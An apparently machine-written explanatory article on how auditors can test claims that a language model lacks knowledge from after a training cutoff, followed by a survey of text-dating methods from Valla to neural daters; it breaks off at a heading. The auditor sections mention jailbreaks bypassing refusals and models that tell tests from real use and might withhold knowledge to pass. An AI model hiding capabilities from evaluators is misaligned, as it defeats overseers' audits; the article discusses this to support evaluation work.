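# Checking What a Language Model Was Never Taught: Text Dating as an Audit of Claimed Knowledge Boundaries

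## What it means to claim that a model lacks knowledge

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and can then write prose and answer questions. Developers usually want a model to learn as much as it can, but a few deliberately keep some text out of training and say that the model therefore lacks whatever that text would have taught it. The excluded text may be everything written after a chosen year, or material that would help somebody make a biological weapon. The model's knowledge boundary is the line between what the developers say the training text contained and what they say they excluded. Leakage is excluded information that reaches the model anyway. Outsiders can partly check such a boundary with text dating, in which linguists and programmers use a text's language and content to estimate when it was written.

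In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model whose training text was meant to include nothing from after 1930. When a user asked it who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. They attribute this answer to imperfect filtering. A shrewd person in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was then governor of New York, but could hardly have guessed the names of his laws. The answer therefore shows that at least some text from after 1930 got into training. It does not show how much got in, or whether the model holds any information about 1940 or 1950.

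People who say that a model "doesn't know" something tend to conflate three claims. The first, exclusion, is that the developers left text containing the information out of the training corpus. The second, absence, is that the model does not hold the information, so nobody could extract it by any means. The third, silence, is that the model does not state the information when people use the model. All three are false of talkie and Roosevelt's presidency. In general, though, each can be true while another is false, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how a model learns.

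### How a model learns from text

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on text up to 1913 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A model is a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights (talkie has 13 billion). Given any text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. At the start these probabilities are useless. Training consists of running the model on real text, comparing its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusting the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The training corpus for talkie contained 260 billion tokens, or twenty for each weight.

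The probability of a whole passage follows by multiplication, as Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, write it:

$$p_{\theta}(x_1, \ldots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Training increases this product for the passages in the corpus. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Suppose a model reads "In 1936 the president was" and gives "Franklin" a probability of 0.02, then gives "Roosevelt" a probability of 0.5 after "Franklin". The full name gets 0.01. A model that had read the newspapers of 1936 might give 0.9 and 0.99, for a product of about 0.89. The first model would most likely write some other name, and a user who saw only its answers could not tell whether it had given Roosevelt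 a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

A model's weights contain no list of the documents it was trained on, so an auditor has to infer from tests that it lacks knowledge of, for example, 1936.

Learning to predict text in this way is called pretraining, and it produces what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a base model. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions. In post-training, developers tune it further on chosen examples, and often reward it for good answers, until it follows instructions and converses. This stage can introduce excluded information. It can also change what a model states without much changing the information it contains. Luo and colleagues asked talkie about 719 historical events from before its cutoff, the date after which its developers say no training text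 was written. The base model answered 2.9% correctly and the post-trained version 34.5%. Post-training may have added a few of those facts, but more likely the base model already contained many of them and was bad at answering questions.

### Where the claims come apart

A model may refuse to answer even though it has the relevant knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that training a model to refuse leaves the underlying capability in place. People can then bring it out with a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round the refusal) or a little further training. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a way to train a modern model not to cite facts from after a set date, and scores it by the share of its claims that do so anyway. A model with a perfect score would still have the later facts in its weights. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth also argue,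 in *History LLMs*, that no prompt can fully rid a modern model of hindsight.

A model can also fail to state a fact it holds without refusing to answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal states whether an answer was correct, compared it with scores based only on the model's token probabilities, and found strong signs that models hold more facts than they express.

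A developer could remove every document stating a fact and find that the model had worked it out from the rest. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether models can do this. In one experiment, researchers tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then name the city as Paris and use that to answer other questions about it, without having the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models faced with complex patterns.

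A claim that a model lacks knowledge also depends a good deal on what counts as "the text". Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English documents but still learned some basic French, because English documents occasionally quote French phrases. Someone who had checked that corpus document by document would have concluded that French was excluded.

Conversely, a model can be trained on something and retain nothing usable. After post-training, the better of two versions of TypewriterLM correctly recalled only 6.2% of 576 events from before its own cutoff. The events were well known, and its 54-billion-token corpus presumably covers a large share of the events it missed. Luo and colleagues allow that a model may have encountered an event in training and be unable to recall it. By the same reasoning, a stray page from 1950 could be in a corpus that supposedly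 ends in 1913 and leave no trace in the model, even though its presence would make the exclusion claim false.

It is hard to tell from the outside which kind of failure a model is showing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but cannot recall, and adds a category for facts that it gets right by inference without having encoded them. The paper acknowledges that some facts in this last category may have been encoded but missed by its tests.

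Finally, a model can state information it lacks if the prompt supplies it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The resulting models lacked the knowledge but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool retrieved it.

### Who draws boundaries, and what for

Historians want a model without hindsight. A scholar of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot set aside the knowledge that war followed, and Göttlich and colleagues observe that training on modern text gives a model the same hindsight. They therefore train Ranke-4B, a family of historical models, which are models trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. The cutoffs for Ranke-4B range from 1913 to 1946. TypewriterLM, another historical model, has a 1913 cutoff because the First World War began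 in 1914.

The makers of talkie would also like to see whether a model can arrive at inventions from after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. That experiment needs a very reliable cutoff, since one leaked magazine article about helicopters could spoil it.

Economists build models by the year so that they can backtest trading rules, which means running them on past data. If a rule relies on a model trained on news from after the trading date, it will look better than it could have done for a trader at the time, a problem called lookahead bias. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a pair of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, for each year from 1999 to 2024. Kelly and colleagues did something similar for 2013 to 2024 with larger models and a trillion tokens of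 web text.

A model's failure to state a fact doesn't help these economists, because they never ask it questions. They feed it news about a company, extract the numbers it computes internally, and fit those numbers to stock returns. A fact that the model would never state could still bias the forecast. He et al. found that portfolios built with ChronoBERT earned about as much for the risk taken as portfolios built with Llama 3.1, a modern model with no such knowledge boundary, and concluded that lookahead bias in this task is modest. The boundary may also reduce general ability. The largest model from Kelly et al. averaged 58.1% on seven standard tests, against 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size, though they attribute the gap mainly to scale.

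Developers filter out hazardous material to guard against adversaries. O'Brien and colleagues worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Existing safeguards added after pretraining fail within several hundred steps of such retraining, often fewer, so a developer who publishes weights needs the model to lack the hazardous knowledge. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can rely more on training the model not to reveal that knowledge, since the company can also monitor what users ask and block what the model writes.

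### What an auditor can get at

How far an outsider can test such claims depends on the access the developer grants. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets an auditor ask questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind the answers, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals and retrain it in any way. Access to the training corpus is separate, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes it as "outside-the-box" access, along with access to source code and documentation.

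An auditor who can see only a model's answers can still ask it about later facts or search its writing for anachronisms, meaning words, styles or facts from too late a date. But Charnock and colleagues warn that sampling answers cannot efficiently cover everything a user might type, so the result depends heavily on how the auditor asks. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model could therefore pass by withholding later knowledge that it would reveal in ordinary conversation.

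Token probabilities avoid part of this difficulty because the auditor supplies the text, so a passage about 1936 receives a score whether or not the model would ever have written it. An auditor with access to the weights can also try to train the model to stop refusing, or train a classifier on its internal states, as *Inside-Out* did.

Only the corpus gives direct evidence of what was excluded from training, but it is far too big to read. A person reading talkie's 260 billion tokens day and night, at 250 words a minute, would need more than a thousand years, so in practice programs search the corpus and people check what the programs flag. The corpus also cannot show what the model retained from it.

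Outsiders tend to get the most access to models where the stakes are lowest. TypewriterLM and the *Deep Ignorance* models have public data and weights. For the leading commercial models, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders can often only ask questions and read the answers, and the developer decides how much access to give. Outsiders also get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

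### One leak against many clean searches

Developers often state a boundary in the strictest terms. According to He and colleagues, their models "never see future data during training". Levine and colleagues call historical models "contamination-free by construction", meaning that modern test questions cannot be in the training text, in the same post that reports the Roosevelt answer. A single leak disproves such a claim, provided the auditor confirms it by ruling out a lucky guess and, ideally, by tracing the information to a document.

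Searching cannot prove that a model lacks knowledge, because a failed search rules out only the leaks it would have caught. Luo and colleagues asked the post-trained talkie 1,025 questions about events after 1930. Under their strict marking, which requires the right year and some correct detail beyond the question's wording, it answered none correctly. Under a looser marking that ignores the year, it answered 0.9% correctly. The model can name the president of 1936, but an auditor who relied on the strict score alone would have passed the model.

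A claim about how much later text entered a corpus has to be checked differently from a claim that a model has no later knowledge. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes models trained on Polish text published up to 1918, and says of a model trained on a bounded period that "it has no posterior knowledge to suppress". But it also reports that later text from one of its two sources, a library of transcribed literature, makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. A single translation from the 1930s contradicts the first statement but is consistent with the second. To refute the second, an auditor would have to estimate how much later text came from that library.

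## How language gives away the date of a text

To estimate how much text from after the cutoff entered a corpus, an auditor has to date individual documents, whose catalogue dates may be missing or wrong. Text that a model writes has no catalogue date. In both cases the auditor can estimate a date from the language itself, because many words, spellings and constructions came into use at a roughly known time.

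### Kinds of evidence

New words are the easiest clues to use. In the television drama *Downton Abbey*, a chauffeur avoids fighting in the First World War because he has a mitral valve prolapse, a heart condition. Ben Schmidt's *Making Downton more traditional* (2012) dates the term's first use to about 1965.

Old words also change their meanings, which linguists call semantic change. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) cite "queen", whose meaning became more specialised. New senses can help date a text just as well as new words, but a search for the word alone will miss them. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, collected examples from the Oxford English Dictionary, which gives the year of the earliest known use for each sense. "Dead" and "thing" are among the oldest words in English, but the earliest known use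 of "dead" to describe a telephone is from 1882, and that of "thing" in the sense of "ironing is not my thing" is from 1936.

Spelling changes too. Zampieri, Malmasi and Dras (2016) point out in *Modeling Language Change in Historical Corpora* that sixteenth-century Portuguese writers used *asi* and *despois* where modern ones use *assim* ("thus") and *depois* ("after"). Spelling is weak evidence on its own, since editors and copyists often modernise it.

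Editors are less likely to rewrite grammar, and grammar depends less on what a text is about. Zampieri and colleagues found that three verbs in a row, as in "seemed to have been born", were typical of twentieth-century Portuguese. A program that used only sequences of three parts of speech assigned 90.7% of passages to the right century. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers made the passages by mixing sentences from only 100 documents, so the program was probably tested on books it had also trained on. In a smaller trial on ordinary excerpts, a program using single parts of speech got 67.4% right, compared with 43.5% for always guessing the nineteenth century.

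Formulas of address go in and out of fashion. In the same collection, the royal title *Sua Majestade* ("Your Majesty") was a strong sign of the seventeenth century, as were the names of Portuguese kings. The names are better classed as a different kind of evidence, references to people, events and things. References can give very precise dates. For example, a text that mentions the Social Security Act as law cannot predate 1935. But a cookery book may contain no datable references.

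### First attestation and the dating rule

The first attestation of a word or sense is the earliest dated text in which anyone has found it. Scholars build a simple rule on it: a text is no older than its newest original feature. "Original" here means that the author put the feature there, and not a later editor or copyist. If $t$ is the date of the text, $u_i$ the date when feature $i$ came into use, and $a_i$ its first attestation, then

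$$t \ge \max_i u_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_i \le a_i$$

The rule depends on when a word was first used, but dictionaries give only its first attestation, which may be much later. A genuine letter from 1917 could contain a word that no dictionary records before 1925. Schmidt's later post, *Downton Abbey anachronisms*, reports that his program flagged "dogsbody" and "cheese souffles", which he thought might both be rare spoken words that happened not to get into print. His working definition of an anachronism, quoted in Language Hat's *Prochronisms*, is therefore a word that somebody at the time was "extraordinarily unlikely" to have used.

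The absence of new features is weaker evidence than their presence. Suppose that writers after 1950 use a certain new phrase once in every $N$ words on average. If its uses fall at random, the chance that a text of $n$ words from that period lacks the phrase is about

$$P(\text{absent}) \approx e^{-n/N}$$

With $N$ at 10,000, a 1,000-word letter has a 90% chance of lacking the phrase, so its absence is almost no evidence of when the letter was written. For a 50,000-word novel, the chance is below 1%. But real words cluster by subject, so a long modern book about sheep might contain no electronics terms. Authors can also avoid new words on purpose. The presence of a phrase is stronger evidence than its absence, because an author in 1917 could use a phrase from 1960 only by happening to coin it early.

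### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is a Latin document in which the Roman emperor Constantine, just after his baptism in the early fourth century, grants Pope Sylvester power over Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Almost everyone accepted it as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla attacked it in his *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, which Christopher Coleman translated into English in 1922. Valla had a motive, since he was secretary to a king in conflict with the pope over Italian territory, but learned readers could check most of his arguments.

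Valla's best argument relies on a factual error in the Donation, which sets the pope above four other great seats of the church, including Constantinople. Later in the document, Constantine announces that he intends to build a city in his own name in the East. Valla points out that at the document's supposed date, nobody had founded Constantinople or even given it that name.

He also objected to the wording. Constantine issues his decree together with "all our satraps", who were provincial governors in ancient Persia. "Whoever heard of satraps being mentioned in the councils of the Romans?" Valla asks. Genuine decrees named the Senate, or the Senate and the Roman people. Valla also considers the reply that many books use the title "patrician" as the Donation does. He essentially applies the dating rule when he answers that those books deal with times after Constantine, so the document must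 also be later.

Valla's complaints about clumsy Latin are less convincing as evidence of date, since people have written badly in every century. But some of what he took for ignorance later helped date the document. He mocked the forger for writing *seu* ("or") to mean "and", and admitted that he could not work out what the word for "banners" meant. Historians later compared the Donation with other Italian documents and found that both usages, along with the Roman satraps, were typical of the eighth century. According to Coleman's introduction, the wording points to the papal secretariat, most probably under Pope Paul I, who reigned from 757 to 767. Valla had shown that the document was too late for Constantine, but working out when it was written required comparison with texts from the forger's own period.

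### Checking every phrase in a script

Valla noticed wording that struck him as odd. Schmidt, then a graduate student in history, wanted a method that did not depend on his own sense of what sounded wrong. He looked up every two-word phrase from a season of *Downton Abbey* in Google's database of phrases in digitised books, and compared how common each was around 1917 and in the 1990s.

Schmidt found 34 phrases that appeared in no English-language book from 1912 to 1921. Some are real mistakes, such as "the rematch", but others, such as "liar while" and "unicorn if", are just rare word pairs. Another 26 phrases did occur in the 1910s but were at least a hundred times as common in modern books, including "black market", which he says did not emerge until 1941.

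Differences in frequency were even more common. The characters say "I must" three times as often as "I need to", while in books of the period the ratio was about three hundred to one. A single "I need to" would not show that the script is modern, because people occasionally wrote it in 1917, but eight or so in a season are far too many.

About half of the show's phrases were more common in 1917 and half in 1995. Even a perfect imitation would contain some phrases that are more common now, because some expressions in any genuine text later become more popular. Schmidt reports that more than a third of the dialogue in a Marx Brothers film is more common today than it was in 1933. Edith Wharton grew up in the 1870s and set *The Age of Innocence* in that decade, but only 40% of the novel's language was more common then than in the 1920s, when it was published.

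Books are an imperfect standard for judging dialogue, because people say things they would not write. Schmidt avoided this problem by comparing *Mad Men*, a drama about advertising in the 1960s, with scripts from that time. In a passage that Isegoria quotes, he reports that films and television shows from the 1960s used "I need to" at most a tenth as often as modern scripts about the decade.

Writers don't do much better when they consult a dictionary. Tony Kushner, who wrote the film *Lincoln*, said that he looked up any questionable word in the Oxford English Dictionary. According to *Anachronism patterns suggest there's nothing special about words* (Schmidt, 2013), the script still contains several words that the dictionary dates to after the film's setting. Presumably Kushner never thought to question them.

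### Anachronisms of fact, style and attitude

An anachronism of fact is an event, object or piece of knowledge from too late a date. KNAU's *Historical Vocab* (2013) mentions the clock that chimes in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* and the Dover mail coach, which Dickens describes as running ten years before it was established. The reference to Constantinople in the Donation of Constantine is another example. A reader can check these anachronisms one at a time, and a single confirmed case may be enough to show that a text was written later than it claims.

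A stylistic anachronism is a word, sense, construction or frequency of use that does not fit the period. An expression such as "the rematch" can be looked up like a fact, but overuse of "I need to" can be detected only by comparing a long text with a large collection of dated writing.

Anachronisms of attitude are the hardest to identify. In one *Downton* scene, the Earl of Grantham wonders whether somebody would be happier with "a more traditional set up". Schmidt argues that a real earl would have thought of a thing as either traditional or not, without degrees in between. More broadly, he complains that the characters get along too easily across class barriers. A writer could make that mistake using only words that were current in 1917, and Schmidt's program would not detect it.

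Questions about later events can reveal whether a historical model knows facts from after its cutoff, and phrase counts can reveal newer phrasing. But a model could pass both tests and still express a later generation's opinions in Edwardian prose. An auditor would struggle to prove that those opinions leaked from later text, because some Edwardians held such views before they became common.

### Where the rule goes wrong

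A single volume can contain text from several periods. Coleman's 1922 book includes his own introduction and translation, Valla's Latin treatise from 1440, and the Donation, an eighth-century document presented as a fourth-century one. The dating rule correctly dates the whole book to 1922 or later, but it would misdate Valla's treatise by almost five centuries unless the auditor first separated the old text from the new. Editorial additions like Coleman's are one way later text can enter a training corpus under an old author's name.

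Unlabeled insertions can be much harder to spot. Valla read the Donation in Gratian's twelfth-century collection of church law and noticed that the oldest copies of the collection lacked it, because somebody had added it later. A copyist may likewise have introduced a single late word into an old text, so scholars prefer to see several late features spread throughout.

An unchanged reprint causes the opposite problem. If a publisher reissues an 1850 novel in 1925, the language is 75 years older than the date on the title page. A filter that uses the publication date will exclude the novel from a corpus that ends in 1913, even though it contains no knowledge from after that year.

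Authors who deliberately write in an old style can hide when they wrote, at least for a while. The BBC's 1990s adaptation of *Pride and Prejudice* took many lines straight from Jane Austen, and between 60% and 67% of its language was more common in 1815 than in 1995, a higher share than in *Downton*. But the scriptwriters also added their own lines, which contained phrases that do not appear in any book from Austen's time.

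Dialects change at different speeds. Americans still say "gotten", which most British speakers gave up long ago, so a reader who knew only British usage might date an American letter too early. Regional differences can also be mistaken for differences in date. Schmidt's list of mistakes in *Downton* includes "cow pie", an American term for what a Briton would have called a cow pat.

### The dispute over biblical Hebrew

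Scholars of the Hebrew Bible face most of these problems at once. They have no original manuscripts, copyists altered the texts over centuries, and later authors may have imitated earlier ones.

In *The Recent Debate on Late Biblical Hebrew*, Avi Hurvitz (2006) describes the sixth century BCE, when the Babylonians exiled many Judeans, as a turning point after which new features appear in Hebrew. One of his favourite examples is the pair of words for "letter", *sēfer* and *ʾiggeret*. Robert Rezetko (2016), a critic of Hurvitz, sets out the evidence in *Biblical Hebrew Changed, but How?* All 13 uses of *ʾiggeret* are in books that everyone agrees are late: Esther, Ezra, Nehemiah and Chronicles. In Samuel, Kings, Isaiah and Jeremiah, which scholars conventionally date earlier, the word is always *sēfer*. Hebrew inscriptions from before the exile also have *sēfer*, while *ʾiggeret* is widespread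 in Aramaic, a related language, after the exile.

The example meets three of Hurvitz's four criteria, which Aaron Hornkohl (2026) lists. The new feature should occur in late books (distribution), earlier books should express the same idea differently (opposition), and sources outside the Bible should confirm the pattern. The fourth, accumulation, is that the text being dated should contain many such features before anyone calls it late. Finding *sēfer* in a text is weak evidence that the text is early, since the word still appears in Esther, a late book.

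Rezetko and his colleagues Ian Young and Martin Ehrensvärd accept that Hebrew changed, and even that *ʾiggeret* became more common over time, but they deny that such changes can reliably date a biblical book. Rezetko observes that in Esther and Chronicles *ʾiggeret* refers to letters about religious festivals and *sēfer* to political ones, so the choice between them may have depended on subject. He concedes, however, that Nehemiah uses *ʾiggeret* for political letters. He also suspects that Hurvitz's reasoning is circular, because Hurvitz contrasts the vocabulary of Chronicles with that of Samuel and Kings, which he treats as early. Some literary scholars think that parts of those books, including the passages with *sēfer*, are late.

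Copying is a more general problem for linguistic dating. Ehrensvärd, Rezetko and Young (2016), in the discussion below their article *An Unsettling Divide in Linguistic Dating and Historical Linguistics*, argue that scribes kept rewriting biblical texts without trying to preserve their distinctive language. Any book would then mix language from different periods. In 2025 they and a fourth scholar called linguistic dating "at best, a hopeful guess", in a passage that PaleoJudaica (2025) quotes.

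Hornkohl, who defends Hurvitz's approach, answers the charge of circularity by starting only from texts whose dates he regards as uncontested: the books agreed to be late, later writings from outside the Bible, and inscriptions from before the exile. He then looks for clusters of late features in the other texts. He grants that scribes changed a great deal, but thinks they left enough unchanged to date the texts. The Great Isaiah Scroll, one of the Dead Sea Scrolls, is an old text with updated language, and scholars can still distinguish the two layers. He also objects to his opponents' statistics, which seemed to show that early and late books contain similar numbers of late features. His opponents counted each feature once, however often it occurred, and used a list of 372 words, whereas Hurvitz's own lexicon has 80.

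Jan Joosten (2026), in *How far back in antiquity can we trace the oral tradition*, adds a check that depends less on prior dates. Linguists can sometimes tell which of two forms is later by comparing the forms themselves. Isaiah and Jeremiah have a native Hebrew form of the word "Arab", while Nehemiah and Chronicles have one influenced by Aramaic, the main source of change in later Hebrew. If the differences were random, the newer-looking forms would not keep appearing in the later books. Joosten says the critics have failed to convince most Hebraists, though he is a party to the dispute.

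Hurvitz's side has the better case when a book contains many late features. It is harder to tell whether a book without them must be early. The critics think a later author could have written good classical Hebrew. Hornkohl replies that every work known on other grounds to be late contains concentrations of late features, so the longer a purely classical text is, the less likely it is to be a late imitation. This argument from absence is reasonable, but he has few securely dated works to test it on, and hardly any Hebrew inscriptions survive from between 600 and 200 BCE.

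Ehrensvärd and colleagues say linguistic dating does work where scholars have plenty of original manuscripts of the same genre with known dates and places, as with medieval French plays. Auditors of English-language historical models are in a similarly good position, since libraries hold vast numbers of dated books and newspapers from the past two centuries.

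## How programs estimate when a text was written

A program can learn from enough dated text how common each word was in each period, and then find the period that best matches an undated document. Researchers call this document dating, and a program that does it a dater. The simplest daters only count words. Later ones rank documents by age, look for sudden rises in a word's use, or use neural networks, which learn by adjusting many weights, as language models do. All daters have to distinguish the time when a text was written from the time it describes. *Improving Temporal Language Models for Determining Time of Non-Timestamped Documents*, by Kanhabua and Nørvåg, gives the example of a document from 2002 about the Viking Age.

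### Counting words in each period

De Jong, Rode and Hiemstra (2005), in *Temporal Language Models for the Disclosure of Historical Text*, worked with Dutch newspaper articles from January 1999 to February 2005. They divided these six years into time slices and built a word-frequency model for each slice. Such a model is just a list of words, with the share of the slice's text that each one makes up. To date a document $d$, the program gives every slice $p$ a score:

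$$\text{Score}(d,p)=\sum_{w\in d}P(w\mid d)\,\log\frac{P(w\mid p)}{P(w\mid C)}$$

Here $P(w\mid d)$ is the share of the document made up of the word $w$, $P(w\mid p)$ is the word's share of the slice, and $P(w\mid C)$ is its share of the whole collection. The program chooses the slice with the highest score. A word like "the" is about equally common in every slice, so its ratio is close to 1 and it adds almost nothing to the score. Kanhabua and Nørvåg mention "tsunami", which was very frequent in 2004 and 2005. If "tsunami" makes up 1% of an article and is twenty times as common in one slice as in the whole collection, it adds 0.01 × ln 20, or about 0.03, to that slice's score.

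Words that never occur in a slice cause trouble. Their estimated probability there is zero, the logarithm is minus infinity, and a single such word rules out the slice whatever the rest of the document suggests. But people may well have used the word at the time, in texts that nobody collected. Programs therefore use smoothing, which gives unseen words a small probability. The simplest kind mixes the slice's own frequencies with those of the whole collection:

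$$P(w\mid p)=\lambda\,\frac{f_{w,p}}{|p|}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{f_{w,C}}{|C|}$$

The $f$ terms count how often the word occurs, $|p|$ and $|C|$ are the total numbers of words, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. For a word missing from the slice, the first term is zero, so the ratio in the score is $1-\lambda$. This means $\lambda$ determines how much one unfamiliar word can affect the date. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, each use of the word counts against the slice by a factor of ten, and if it is 0.999, by a factor of a thousand.

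In *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012) tried several values of $\lambda$ and settled on 0.999 for biographies and short stories, but 0.5 or less for short lists of historical events. They also tried Dirichlet smoothing, which increases $\lambda$ as the amount of text grows. Kanhabua and Nørvåg suggest filling gaps from nearby slices instead. If the Olympic Games appear in a collection's texts from 1996 and 2004 but not in those from 2000, their program would give 2000 the lower of the two neighbouring counts. They had only about eight years of data, which was too little to test the idea.

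Narrower slices allow a more precise date but contain less text, so their word frequencies are less reliable. Kumar and colleagues got the best results with 10-year slices for biographies and stories, and 50-year slices for the lists of events. Their program gives the middle year of the slice it chooses, so even if it always chose the right slice, it would be off by an average of 2.5 years with 10-year slices and 12.4 years with 50-year slices.

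They also compared two ways of choosing a slice. One picks the slice whose word frequencies have the lowest divergence from the document's, meaning that they differ from them least:

$$D(d\,\|\,p)=\sum_{w\in d}P(w\mid d)\,\log\frac{P(w\mid d)}{P(w\mid p)}$$

The other method picks the slice whose model makes the document most probable. The two methods are nearly the same. In both the divergence formula and de Jong's score, only $P(w\mid p)$ varies from slice to slice, so both rank the slices by $\sum P(w\mid d)\log P(w\mid p)$, which is the log-probability of the document divided by its length in words.

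An advantage of the probability version is that the program can combine it with a prior, which is how likely each period was before seeing the text. Kumar and colleagues used each slice's share of the training documents as the prior. On short stories averaging 14,000 words, their best results were identical with and without it, probably because the evidence from so many words outweighs any moderate prior.

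### A ten-word example

With a short text, the prior can matter more than the words. Take an invented passage, "We listened to the wireless before the motor-car arrived to-day", and two period models, one for 1890–1913 and one for 1920–1943. Suppose that six of the ten words are equally common in both periods and that the other four have these invented frequencies per million words:

| Word | 1890–1913 | 1920–1943 | Later ÷ earlier | Natural log of ratio |
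|---|---|---|---|---|
| wireless | 10 | 80 | 8 | 2.08 |
| listened | 40 | 60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| motor-car | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| to-day | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | −0.41 |

The logarithms add up to 1.39. Each of these words is a tenth of the passage, so the later period scores 0.139 higher under de Jong's formula. Multiplying that by the ten words gives the difference in log-probability, 1.39. Since $e^{1.39}$ is 4, the passage is four times as probable under the later model as under the earlier one. If the two periods were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 4 to 1 that the passage comes from the later period, or a probability of 80%.

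Now suppose that the passage comes from a collection in which 99 documents out of 100 are from the earlier period. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from the words by the prior odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{late}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{early}\mid\text{text})}=4\times\frac{1}{99}\approx 0.04$$

The probability that the passage is late is now about 4%, so the program should call it early.

A passage of 100 words with the same mixture would give odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, which easily outweighs this prior. But these odds are far too high, because the formula treats every word as independent evidence. An author who writes "wireless" once will probably write it again, so the second use adds little evidence about the date, but the formula still multiplies the odds by eight again.

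An auditor can check these odds by measuring how often a dater is right when it is confident. Kanhabua and Nørvåg define confidence as the logarithm of the ratio of the best slice's score to the second-best slice's. Their program was right 54% of the time when it dated every web page in a test set, and 91% of the time when it answered only above a high level of confidence. But at that level it skipped two thirds of the pages it would have dated correctly. A high threshold therefore suits an auditor who needs a few convincing examples of late text in a corpus, but a developer trying to remove all the late text would miss too much of it.

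### Word order, ranking and bursts

A program that dates texts by counting words can be more accurate if it gives more weight to informative words. Kanhabua and Nørvåg gave extra weight to words that occur in only a few time slices, and treated phrases such as "United States" as single terms. They trained the program on pages from ten news outlets and tested it on five others. The share of pages it assigned to the right year rose from 53.6% to 71.6%.

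A model can also take word order into account. In *Shamela*, Belinkov, Magidow and colleagues (2016) dated Arabic books with models that predict each word from the four before it. They trained one model for roughly each century of the Islamic calendar and chose the century whose model gave the book the highest probability per word. This method identified the correct century for 43% of books, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common century. The correct century was among its top three choices for more than 70% of books.

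A classifier that sorts texts into time slices treats mistaking 1850 for 1860 as no better than mistaking it for 1950. Ranking methods avoid this by learning which of two documents is older. *SemEval 2015, Task 7* (Popescu and Strapparava, 2015) describes one such system, AMBRA, which represents each document by features such as its vocabulary, grammar, and average word and sentence length. The system learns a weight for each feature so that the weighted total tends to be higher for the newer document in a pair. It skips pairs whose possible dates overlap, because their order is uncertain. A program can then sort documents by their totals to estimate their order of age, and date an unknown document from its dated neighbours.

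Other programs look for bursts, which are short periods when a word is much more common than usual and which occur often in news text. BurstySimDater combines bursts with similarity of vocabulary. *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks* (Vashishth, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2019), which uses the program for comparison, reports that it found the right year for 45.9% of Associated Press articles and 38.5% of *New York Times* articles.

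### Neural daters

All these methods have difficulty with a document that mentions 1995 and then describes something that happened "four years after". The text must date from 1999 or later, but a program that counts words will see a strong link to 1995. Vashishth and colleagues built NeuralDater to handle such cases, in four steps:

1. A neural network reads the text in both directions and represents each word by a list of numbers that depends on the words around it.
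2. A second network updates these numbers along the grammatical links in each sentence, so that a verb's numbers reflect its subject even when several words separate them.
3. Separate software extracts events and time expressions and works out which came before which. A third network passes information along these links to a point that stands for the document's unknown date.
4. A classifier turns the result into a probability for each year.

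NeuralDater found the right year for 64.1% of Associated Press articles from 1995 to 2010 and 58.9% of *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 1996. A much simpler program, which used word counts and time expressions, reached 57.5% and 50.5%. Removing the grammatical links from NeuralDater reduced its accuracy on the Associated Press articles to 60.5%. NeuralDater did worse on articles that mention no year and often failed on reports of minor local incidents.

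Most newer text-dating programs start from a pretrained language model. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) describes a general move from word statistics and handwritten rules to such models. The developer adds a final step that outputs a probability for each time period, then fine-tunes the model by adjusting its weights on dated examples. Because the model already represents much about grammar and meaning, it needs fewer dated texts than a network trained from scratch.

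Some developers also make time part of pretraining. *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024) presents BiTimeBERT 2.0, which learned from news articles partly by predicting their dates. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Time-Aware Language Modeling for Historical Text Dating* that most neural dating models ignore changes in word meaning and that few can handle long documents. They designed a model to address both problems.

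### How accurate daters are

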